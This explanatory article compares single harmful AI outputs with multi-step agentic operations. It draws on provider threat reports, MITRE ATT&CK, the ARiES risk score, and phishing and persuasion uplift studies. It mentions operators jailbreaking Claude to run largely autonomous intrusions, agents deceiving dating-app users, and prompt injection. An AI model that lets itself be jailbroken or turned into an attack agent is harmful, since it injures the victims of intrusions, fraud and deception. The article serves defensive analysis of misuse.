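# Misuse of AI assistants: multi-step operations compared with single harmful outputs

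## A single harmful output and a multi-step operation

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests written in ordinary language, and some people use them to do harm. They may want a single harmful output, such as a deceptive message, a fake image or a piece of malicious code, or they may want help with a whole operation, meaning a set of linked steps towards one harmful goal, usually spread over many tools, accounts and days. The distinction matters to the companies that run assistants because a safeguard that checks each request separately can miss an operation made up of a hundred requests that each look harmless.

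### Assistants, agents and accounts

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to reply sensibly to what someone types. A request and its reply are an exchange. A session is a connected series of exchanges in which the model can draw on what came earlier.

To use an assistant, a person normally opens an account with the provider, the company that runs it. A developer who wants to build an AI model into a program gets an API key, a secret code that the program sends with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner. Anyone who gets hold of the key can therefore run up the owner's bill, and the thief's requests appear in the provider's records as the owner's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists this disguise among the reasons criminals steal keys, along with free computing power and the money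 they can make by selling working keys on the black market.

A language model by itself only produces text. It affects anything else through tool calls, in which it writes a short instruction in a fixed format, for instance to open a web page or run a program. Other software carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, which the model uses to decide what to do next. An agent is a model that has a goal and a set of tools and repeats this loop, choosing each step itself.

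Programmers call the code, instructions, files and tools around the model a scaffold. A scaffold usually includes stored notes, since a model starts each session afresh unless the software around it supplies a record of the last one. Programmers use scaffolds every day for legitimate work, but stored notes are also useful to people running propaganda campaigns. Anthropic found some of them reusing files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, so the people producing the content never had to coordinate or even know one another.

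Providers' usage policies list what customers may not do. OpenAI strictly prohibits using its tools' output for fraud or scams, a rule it repeats in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Anthropic forbids a range of uses, including weapons design and development, and a separate policy limits the countries from which people may use Claude. Many of these rules depend on the customer's purpose, which the wording of a request often does not reveal, since a tourist and a swindler can ask for the same translation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), a meaningful share of the activity its investigators look into falls into this "gray zone" of dual-use requests, which serve honest and harmful purposes equally well, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website.

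### The same fraud in two forms

Take an invented case. A fraudster wants restaurant owners to pay a renewal fee for a hygiene certificate that does not exist.

In the simple version, the fraudster spends about a minute with an assistant, asking for a polite payment reminder and copying the reply. He does everything else himself, including finding the restaurants, sending the letters, dealing with suspicious owners who phone, and keeping a list of who has paid.

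In the elaborate version, the fraudster gives an agent the goal, a web browser, a mailbox and a spreadsheet. The agent looks up restaurants and their owners and sends each owner a letter addressed by name. When an owner writes back to ask which office issued the demand, the agent replies. It records who has paid and who is wavering, and resumes work on the list the next morning. The fraudster checks in occasionally and collects the money.

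The fraud is a multi-step operation in both cases, since even the man with one copied letter has many steps to complete. The important difference is how many of those steps involve the assistant.

A single harmful output and a multi-step operation differ in when the harm happens. When an assistant writes one letter for a fraudster, nobody loses anything unless he sends it and somebody pays, and the provider is unlikely to hear about it. OpenAI met this problem with a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked ChatGPT for building blocks of code and then, the company believed, assembled them elsewhere. It could not verify anything he did off its platform. An agent that sends the letters itself reaches victims while it is still working. Something similar happened in April 2026, when an app studio in China was using Claude to play the customers' matches on a network of more than 20 dating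 apps that it advertised as fully human, so the replies themselves deceived the customers. Anthropic tracks the studio as GTG-15001, giving a GTG number to each group it has observed misusing AI. It counted about 2.36 million messages from these personas in two weeks, in conversations with at least 25,000 people.

Agents also change the division of labour. A man answering suspicious restaurateurs by himself can defraud only a limited number of them, and fraudsters have traditionally got round that limit by hiring people. One scam centre that OpenAI banned, very probably in Myanmar, had used ChatGPT to write material for its frauds, draw up staff schedules, and assign desks and dormitory places, which suggests that it had a large staff. An agent can do much of the work of such a staff, though so far not all of it. The dating studio still recruited real people for live video calls and put them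 in the same feed as the AI personas, at about one person to three personas. In the computer intrusions that Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

The provider can tell almost nothing from the single letter, because plenty of honest businesses ask for help with a payment reminder. The agent leaves much more evidence, since the search for restaurants, the letters, the owners' worried replies and the list of payments all pass through the model. Anyone who read all of it would understand it at once, but each piece can look as ordinary as the payment reminder. The dating studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible from inside any one exchange. It had the same difficulty with a procurement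 manager in Moscow who was using Claude to get round European export controls, since his requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches all seemed mundane individually. Operators can also split the work between companies. The dating studio used another provider's model to suggest replies to its human workers and an image-editing model to make profile pictures, so Anthropic's records covered only part of the scheme.

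The provider has one chance to stop the single letter, when it is requested. The model can decline to write it, or a classifier, a separate model that scores requests and replies for signs of prohibited use, can block it. After that, stopping it is up to the email company, the bank and the restaurant owner. With the agent, the provider has a chance at every step. If it misses the first ten, it can still close the account at the eleventh and prevent the steps that would have followed. Catching the operation early is far better, because closing the account doesn't help owners who have already paid. Anthropic points out that it may find a propaganda campaign while the operators are still planning it, whereas a social media company usually finds it only once the posts are circulating. A banned operator also keeps everything the model has already made. A consultant who used Claude to engineer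 a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service lost his account, but the platform itself ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

### Cases in between

Real cases seldom match either version of the restaurant fraud exactly. Bulk generation, in which someone obtains the same kind of output over and over, falls between the two. An early example is comment spamming, apparently from the Philippines, which is one of the ten cases in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of accounts, probably in China, that generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. A single comment of this kind is not obviously harmful, since many Americans hold that opinion, but the covert campaign behind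 it broke the rules.

A French advertising agency took bulk generation a good deal further. Anthropic, which labels the case GTG-54002, traced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages to the agency's account. They filled roughly 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, with a matching set of accounts on X and more than 250 further fake accounts to comment on the stories. Each request to Claude demanded the same fixed format, length limits and number of links, so that software could publish the results automatically. Going by that description, this was a production line more than an agent: people and ordinary software had settled the sequence in advance, and the model's job was to fill in the next article. Yet few people would call it a case of single harmful outputs. (Hardly anyone read the articles, as far as Anthropic could tell.)

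Other schemes mix the methods. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that it named "Date Bait". The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and posted them on social media, where they reached young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to an automated chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over, pasting messages into ChatGPT to translate them or make them more persuasive. The scammers also had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each victim with the sum they hoped to extract. OpenAI called the scheme semi-automated, which seems right, since the chatbot did one job unaided and people handled the rest. Judging by their messages, the scammers appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not check this figure.

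An operation can also make fairly little use of AI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI's investigators were looking into some AI-generated social media posts in August 2026 when they came upon a much larger Russian scheme. The posts were the only part of it that an AI company could see. The scheme centred on the website of a supposed expert institute, stocked with copied and misattributed academic work. In October the company published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, on one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian campaign had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

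Anthropic describes the use of Claude in computer intrusions as a spectrum. At one end, people talk to Claude as they would to an engineering colleague, and it helps them write malicious software. Further along, Claude runs commands inside a victim's network while a person makes each decision about targets. At the far end, groups of agents work on several victims in parallel for hours or days with very little supervision. Anthropic warns against treating this spectrum as a scale of danger. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reports.

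### What providers reported, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI continued to see hostile actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining new offensive capability from its models. Scammers, for example, mostly wanted translations, messages and social media content.

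Within weeks, Google and Anthropic reported something different. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), dated 5 November, described a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in which attackers had started to deploy malicious software that used AI to alter its own behaviour while running. The same month, Anthropic described a campaign of largely autonomous intrusions by a suspected state-sponsored group, GTG-1002.

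The reports of early 2026 were less dramatic. Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* mainly described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published the same month, stressed that hostile actors typically combined AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models at different stages. Google's May edition described "industrial-scale" use, and its September edition was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy".

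In a majority of the cyber operations covered in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI carried out the work directly or orchestrated it. Anthropic wrote that the methods of the November 2025 campaign had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group likewise described attackers as increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks.

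Google and Anthropic run different models and employ different investigators, so their agreement on the trend is some evidence for it. Still, these reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish and have products to sell. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promotes its own AI security service. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so the majority it reports covers only the cyber cases in an unusual set. OpenAI's reports focus more on scams and propaganda, so they would hardly reflect a change in how people break into computers. OpenAI comes closest to describing everyday misuse in its October 2025 report, where it remarks that most of the interactions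 banned scammers had with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks like translation.

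## How misuse is classified

Companies, academics and security specialists have drawn up several classifications of misuse, which differ in what they classify. Some categorize the harmful outputs people get from a model. Others categorize the methods attackers use, the audience a campaign reaches, or how much of the work a person hands over to the model. The choice makes little difference for a single harmful output, which usually fits under an obvious heading such as fraud or malware. But for a multi-step operation, it can determine whether readers would know that an agent had done most of the work.

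### Lists of harms

The most familiar way to classify misuse is by subject, as in the list of prohibited uses in a provider's policy. Anthropic organised its September 2026 report this way. Its seven areas are computer intrusions, covert propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological weapons, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

Academic lists are broader. Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, searched for publications from January 2021 to June 2025, narrowed 1,986 records to 200, and interviewed ten safety engineers and policymakers. They considered only text-based models above a certain size. Their taxonomy has five groups of harm, roughly following the stages of a model's development and use: harms from building the model, such as using people's data without consent; harms in what it writes; misuse; effects on society;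 and harms in particular fields, such as education. Misuse is divided into deliberately creating harmful content, deceptive practices, and attacks on security and privacy.

A list like this suits a single harmful output, because a reviewer can usually identify the subject by reading it. The user's purpose can still change the classification. For example, Chen and colleagues searched for studies of hate speech under direct output harms, but hate speech that a user deliberately requests would presumably count as misuse.

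Lists of harms are much less useful for classifying operations. Both versions of the hygiene-certificate fraud would count as deceptive practices, although the model writes one letter in the simple version and more or less runs the business in the elaborate one. A large operation can also fit under several headings. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, copied drone manufacturers' mailboxes, took over people's WhatsApp accounts and accessed live camera streams. Anthropic files the case under cyber operations, though much of it would fit just as well under surveillance.

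An earlier taxonomy, made in 2024 by Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google, focused more on methods. They sorted about 200 incidents reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024, separating tactics that exploit a model's abilities, such as impersonating a real person or fabricating evidence, from attacks on the AI system itself, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Most of the incidents involved easily available tools and needed little technical skill. Tactics describe what a person is doing more closely than subject headings do, but each one still describes a single use of a model. That approach was reasonable in early 2024, when few people had agents that could carry out long tasks.

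### Techniques and stages: MITRE ATT&CK

Security specialists had a shared vocabulary for multi-step operations well before AI assistants existed. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used in real intrusions. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific variant. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting in, and phishing with a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. Each technique has an identifier so that analysts can refer to it unambiguously. T1587, for example, is the development of capabilities such as malware.

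According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of the ATT&CK catalogue came out on 13 October 2026. Its section on company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide to the catalogue, Rees warns against reading the tactics as a strict timeline, since attackers skip stages, go back, and may explore a network five times.

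ATT&CK suits operations far better than a list of harms does, because an analyst can work through an intrusion and mark everything the attackers did. But it gives an action the same identifier whether a person typed the commands or a model chose them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue, as a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS is mainly useful when the AI is the target, so it does not make this distinction either.

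### Reach: the Breakout Scale

Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, need a different measure, because ten thousand posts achieve very little if nobody reads them. Ben Nimmo, later one of the authors of OpenAI's misuse reports, published the Breakout Scale in 2020 to rank these campaigns by how far they spread. It has six categories:

1. The campaign stays within one community on one platform.
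2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or stays within one community on each of several platforms.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

The French advertising agency's fake newsrooms would probably rank no higher than Category Two, since hardly anyone read their 8,913 articles. Three human-written posts that reached the evening news would rank higher. The scale is therefore a useful check on reports about AI, in which a large volume of output can easily be mistaken for a large effect. However, it does not measure how the operators produced the material, so a campaign that replaced its hired writers with an agent would stay in the same category unless its posts spread further.

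### Who decides the next step

Anthropic places computer intrusions on a range from conversational help to runs with very little supervision, according to how people and models divide the work. The easiest way to locate a case on this range is to ask whether a person or the model decides what happens next.

A group can be hard to classify because it may work in several of these ways at once. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that Anthropic believes is based in Changsha, had thirteen agents collecting material from websites on a schedule and others looking for software flaws while the operators were away. The operators took a more direct part in some of the intrusions. A single label for the group would not fit all of its work, so it seems better to classify each line of work separately.

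### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also applied ATT&CK to 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts during the year, but the researchers chose these because they had enough detail about what the users had done.

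For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics in that version and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

People who asked one bad question and gave up probably left too little detail to be included in the sample, so the figures are not a reliable guide to malicious users in general. Guru and colleagues also count each account as one actor, although a gang can share an account and one person can open several.

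Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks; 574 (69%) sought help with developing capabilities, and 560 of those wanted malware. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from the first computer an attacker breaks into to others on the same network. Attackers usually need to do this because the first computer seldom holds anything valuable.

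The gap between 69% and 6.5% roughly matches the distinction between single outputs and operations. A model can write malware in a few exchanges without knowing anything about the victim, whereas each step of lateral movement depends on what the attacker found in the previous one. Although 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most users did not run operations of that kind, and preparation was still the most common use.

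### Why the ARiES score adds

Guru and colleagues devised the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100, to identify which accounts deserved the most attention. It has three parts, which rate how much of a threat the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how large an impact the activity had or could have had.

Computer security traditionally calculates risk as threat × vulnerability × impact. This works for judging whether an attack is likely to succeed, because an attack that lacks any one of the three will fail. But a single zero also makes the whole score zero, so ARiES adds its parts instead.

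The authors give the example of a novice who is experimenting with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that can spread by itself between computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each part of the score is out of 10, and the novice gets 0 for threat because he means no harm, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for potential impact. Multiplying gives 0, and adding gives 17 out of 30. Their other example is someone who clearly intends harm and has built working malware with Claude, but has no known victim. Multiplying would again give 0, even though this is when Anthropic would most like to catch him.

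The authors accept that an additive score cannot predict whether an attack will succeed, and describe it as a measure of how concerning a case is. The score also measures AI's role less directly than readers might expect from its name, because only one of its three parts concerns what the model contributed. A notorious spy agency that got little help from Claude could therefore score higher than a beginner who got a great deal.

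The accounts that used a model for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was nearly as strong a marker of high risk. Part of that result may be circular, because lateral movement is among the techniques with the highest risk weights in the scoring. Guru and colleagues tested for another kind of circularity by removing technical sophistication from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the old and new rankings (1 would mean they were identical). An attacker's skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, which means it accounts for about 8% of the variation.

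### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that the study scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The techniques used also shifted toward higher risk. Account discovery, which means finding out what user accounts exist in a network after entering it, rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

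Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It is hard to say how much, because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic both caught and could describe in detail. The move towards later stages of an attack is some evidence of a real change in behaviour, but the figures would have moved in the same way if Anthropic had only become better at spotting live intrusions.

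It is also a little surprising that the scores rose so much when the overall mix of techniques changed so little. The most common techniques stayed much the same all year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. The scores may have risen so much because many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium risk, and a small shift moved a lot of them across it.

### Why counting techniques fails

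Investigators have often judged attackers by how many techniques they use, on the reasonable assumption that each one takes time to learn. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques, the median in their sample, might have pointed to a mature and well-funded group five years ago. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

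GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored group that ran largely autonomous intrusions in 2025, scored 100, the maximum. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar range, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

A count of techniques includes each kind of action only once, so scanning thirty networks counts the same as scanning one. The study's totals suggest that repetition added little, since 13,873 observations over 832 accounts is about 17 each, barely more than the median of 16 distinct techniques. The count also leaves out order and speed. An amateur who spent six months asking a chatbot for help with 30 techniques, one after another, and never combined them would have the same ATT&CK profile as an agent that strung the same 30 together in an afternoon, using the passwords it stole at one step to log in at the next.

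Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's exceptional score to orchestration, meaning that the model chained the stages of the attack together and made decisions along the way. They may well be right, but this case is not proof, because a suspected state group that had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries would presumably score high on threat and impact even if people had typed every command. Orchestration seems a better guide to how much a few people can attempt than to how much damage any one attack will do.

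### Has MITRE added an identifier for orchestration?

When the study appeared in June 2026, ATT&CK had no identifier for agentic orchestration, and Anthropic was discussing possible changes to the catalogue with MITRE. Version 19, released on 28 April, had already added the techniques "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services" and an entry for an AI-orchestrated campaign, according to the security company SCYTHE. It also split the defence evasion tactic in two, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). This split will make later studies harder to compare with Anthropic's, in which 84.4% of the accounts used a model for defence evasion, more than for any other tactic.

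In October, MITRE went further with version 20, announcing new AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and adding a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees marks direct and indirect prompt injection as new, along with a technique called "Anti-Automation Evasion". In prompt injection, an attacker gives a model malicious instructions, either directly or through something the model reads. A Japanese article by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also mentions data theft by AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords.

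None of these is an identifier for orchestration. Data theft by an agent comes closest, but that is one stage of an operation. MITRE's totals rose by five techniques and four sub-techniques between versions 19 and 20, and the additions that Rees and 三村 describe appear to account for all nine. So ATT&CK probably still has no way to record that a model ran an attack from one stage to the next, except in the written description of a case.

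### One case under every scheme

GTG-1002 is a good test of these classification schemes because its operation combined many techniques with unusual autonomy. Each scheme's classification of the operation is defensible but leaves out something an investigator would want to know.

| Scheme | Classification of GTG-1002 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms | An attack on security and privacy | The scale of the operation; one malicious script would go under the same heading |
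| Tactics of misuse (2024) | Jailbreaking, because the operators got round Claude's safeguards | The intrusions that followed |
| ATT&CK | 30 techniques by Anthropic's count | Who or what chose each step |
| Breakout Scale | No category, because the group was not trying to reach an audience | The entire case |
| Range of autonomy | The far end, with little supervision | The choice of victims and the damage to them |
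| ARiES | 100 out of 100 | How far the score reflects the AI, as opposed to the attacker or the impact |

Analysts can classify the same operation differently even when they use the same scheme. MITRE's ATT&CK entry for GTG-1002 lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, while Anthropic lists 30. Changes between versions of the catalogue explain a little of this difference. MITRE's table includes "Generate Content", for the documentation that Claude wrote during the attack, and version 18 had no such technique. MITRE writes in the opening description that the agents worked with minimal human involvement, but the table has no row for that.

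Guru and colleagues list two lateral movement techniques for the group: logging in to other computers remotely and exploiting flaws in remote services. It is more puzzling that MITRE's table includes neither, since its description of the group mentions lateral movement. MITRE also records that the group used stolen credentials to get into internal systems, but classifies this as the use of valid accounts. Lateral movement techniques were the strongest sign of a high-risk actor in Anthropic's study, so an analyst who searched for them in such tables would miss the study's highest-scoring actor.

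## What a single harmful output adds

A sexual image of a real person, made without her consent, wrongs her even if its maker never does anything else with it, whereas a deceptive email hurts nobody if it is never sent. Both are single harmful outputs, but estimating how much AI adds to the harm requires different questions. For the image, it is mostly enough to ask how many more people can now make one. For the email, the estimate has to compare how many recipients fall for it with how many would have fallen for what the fraudster would have sent without AI. Propaganda, exploit code and biological advice require the same kind of comparison as the email.

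### Images that do harm as soon as someone makes them

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude one. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the politicians who steered a ban on the apps through Parliament, as saying that they affect real people, overwhelmingly women, and are meant to humiliate. The ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

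Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes its three parts. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if it is intended to make such content. They also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safety measures against it, which extends the ban to general image generators whose makers never intended this use. Those who deploy a system may not use it to make the content. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

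The EU ban covers lifelike pictures, videos and sound recordings that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict them in a sexual act, unless they have freely and explicitly agreed (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

That wording applies whether or not anyone publishes the image or uses it for blackmail, though either would make the harm worse. Lawmakers could hardly treat deceptive emails the same way, because a ban on systems that can write a persuasive email would outlaw every assistant on the market.

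Even here, a provider cannot tell from an image whether the person in it consented. But it can refuse to make sexual images of real people at all, which will hurt few honest customers. Enforcing a legal ban may be harder. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but most of the operators evidently did not close their sites to Europeans in advance.

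### Uplift

For outputs that do harm only when someone uses them, the useful measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the best alternative available without it. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, this is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with the best alternative

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man selling fake hygiene certificates writes to 1,000 restaurants. If an assistant writes his letter, 35 owners pay. If he writes it himself in poor English, 10 pay. If he adapts a payment reminder he finds on the web, 30 pay. The web reminder is his best alternative, so the assistant's uplift is 3.5% − 3.0%, or half a percentage point, which is five more victims. Using his own letter as the baseline would give 2.5 points and attribute to the assistant 20 victims he could have defrauded without it.

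How much a single harmful output adds also depends on who is using it. A swindler who already writes perfect business English might gain nothing from the assistant, and one who can afford a professional copywriter might do worse with the assistant than with the copywriter. On difficult technical tasks, though, beginners do not always gain the most, because they may not notice when the model is wrong.

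Most experiments stop a step or two short of the harm itself. Researchers can easily ask people whether a scam letter looks genuine, but counting how many call the number on it is harder, and collecting their money would be unethical. A gain measured at an early step can disappear before the last step.

Some studies report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, but a ratio means little without the starting rate and the size of the harm. An increase from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 4 is fourfold, but it adds only three successes. That increase is trivial for fraud but could matter enormously for a biological weapon.

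Companies' threat reports tend to use "uplift" more loosely. Anthropic describes it as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This includes what people gain when AI does the work for them. Investigators who have only one attacker to study must guess what that person would have managed without AI. Controlled experiments avoid this guess by giving similar people different tools.

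### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and spear phishing emails are written for one particular recipient. The most informative experiment on AI-written phishing is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which targeted 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's regular security training. About half of the employees had public information linked to their email addresses.

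AI models personalised emails to 3,310 of the people with public information, using the first five web pages from a search for each person's address. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to another 100, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by people and one by AI. The links led to a page explaining that the email was part of the training.

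The AI-personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 4.1% for the generic human email and 3.7% for the generic AI one. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, while *AI Goes Phishing*, the announcement from their institute, BIFOLD, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures appear to be right, as the first is relative to the generic AI email and the second to the human one.

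Neither comparison is quite fair. The personalised emails went only to people with public information, whereas most of the generic ones went to people without any, who clicked less often, perhaps because more of their accounts were dormant. Fortunately, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. The table uses the study's counts of clicks per delivered email, which put the AI-personalised rate at 10.4%. (The published 10.0% is per email sent.)

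| Alternative to the AI-personalised email | Click rate | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Generic human email, all recipients | 4.1% | about 6 |
| Generic human email, only people with public information | 4.9% | about 5 |
| Generic AI email, only people with public information | 6.8% | about 4 |
| Personalised human email | 24.2% | about −14 |

So whether the AI emails helped depends on what the attacker would have done otherwise. They raise the click rate by around five percentage points for a criminal who would have sent everyone the same message, but one who would have researched each victim loses more than half of his clicks by using them, although he could never write to 3,310 people that way. The human figure comes from only 99 delivered emails, so it could easily be off by eight points in either direction, but the gap is too large to be chance.

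The two generic emails are better evidence of the value of AI's prose. Their click rates, 3.7% and 4.1%, are too close to distinguish statistically, so there is no sign that AI's writing made a message sent to everybody more effective. However, the AI email invited staff to a survey, while the human one was a password-reset message much like those in earlier training. Employees may have learned to recognise such messages, which would bias any comparison with the human email in AI's favour.

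Czybik and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because they used fairly small models on their own computers and had warned the staff to expect phishing. They are probably right about the models. But clicking a link does not by itself give away a password, and the experiment did not measure how many people would have gone on to enter one.

The researchers were surprised that people with the most public information clicked on only 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with more than 12% for those with less. The models had paraphrased the longer profiles and dropped much of the concrete detail, which may have made the emails less convincing. People with a large public presence may also be warier. They clicked slightly less on generic emails too, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

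AI matched human experts in a smaller experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% when a person helped the AI. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so one person's click changed the rate by about four percentage points. The equal rates could therefore hide a sizeable advantage for either the AI or the experts, but the difference from the control group is much more certain.

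Other researchers ask people what they think of an email without testing whether they fall for it. In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on social media less suspicious than samples of real phishing. That is a low bar, because much real phishing is crude. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew that they were judging simulated phishing and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. As the paper cautions, this choice is not the same as observed clicking. Such studies can show which details make a message believable, but they are weak evidence of how many people would fall for it during a busy workday.

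### Political persuasion

Research on persuasion has been more divided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Some studies found AI more persuasive and others found people more persuasive, and context explained much of the variation.

More recent models have done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) studied 12,988 people recruited through an online survey platform in August 2025. On immigration, some watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the cheaper in-state rate for college tuition. Others discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Immediately afterward, the researchers asked participants whether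 they supported the policy.

The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the human video raised it by 13.5. Both estimates have a margin of error of two or three points. The chatbots' uplift over the video was therefore about 7 points, a gap that would be very unlikely if the two were equally persuasive. All four chatbots outperformed the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbots argued their assigned side in every conversation.

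The human comparison failed for the minimum wage because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their own earlier study. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points. The earlier video had moved it by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The uplift is therefore about 4 points without the adjustment and about 8 with it, which makes the immigration result more reliable.

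In a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and newer models, the researchers left out the human comparison because the older models had already outperformed the videos. The experiment can show how persuasive the newer chatbots were, but it does not provide a new measurement of uplift.

Even the immigration result doesn't show that AI writes better propaganda than people do. The typical conversation lasted seven turns, with the chatbot writing 614 words and responding to the participant's own views, while the video lasted a minute at most and could not respond to anything. A human canvasser given the same amount of time would have been a tougher comparison. The experiment is also weak evidence about propaganda articles, which cannot adapt to their readers and may not have any readers, as happened with the French agency's fake newsrooms. The participants were paid volunteers,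 and they were questioned immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how many still held their new opinion a week later or whether it changed any votes.

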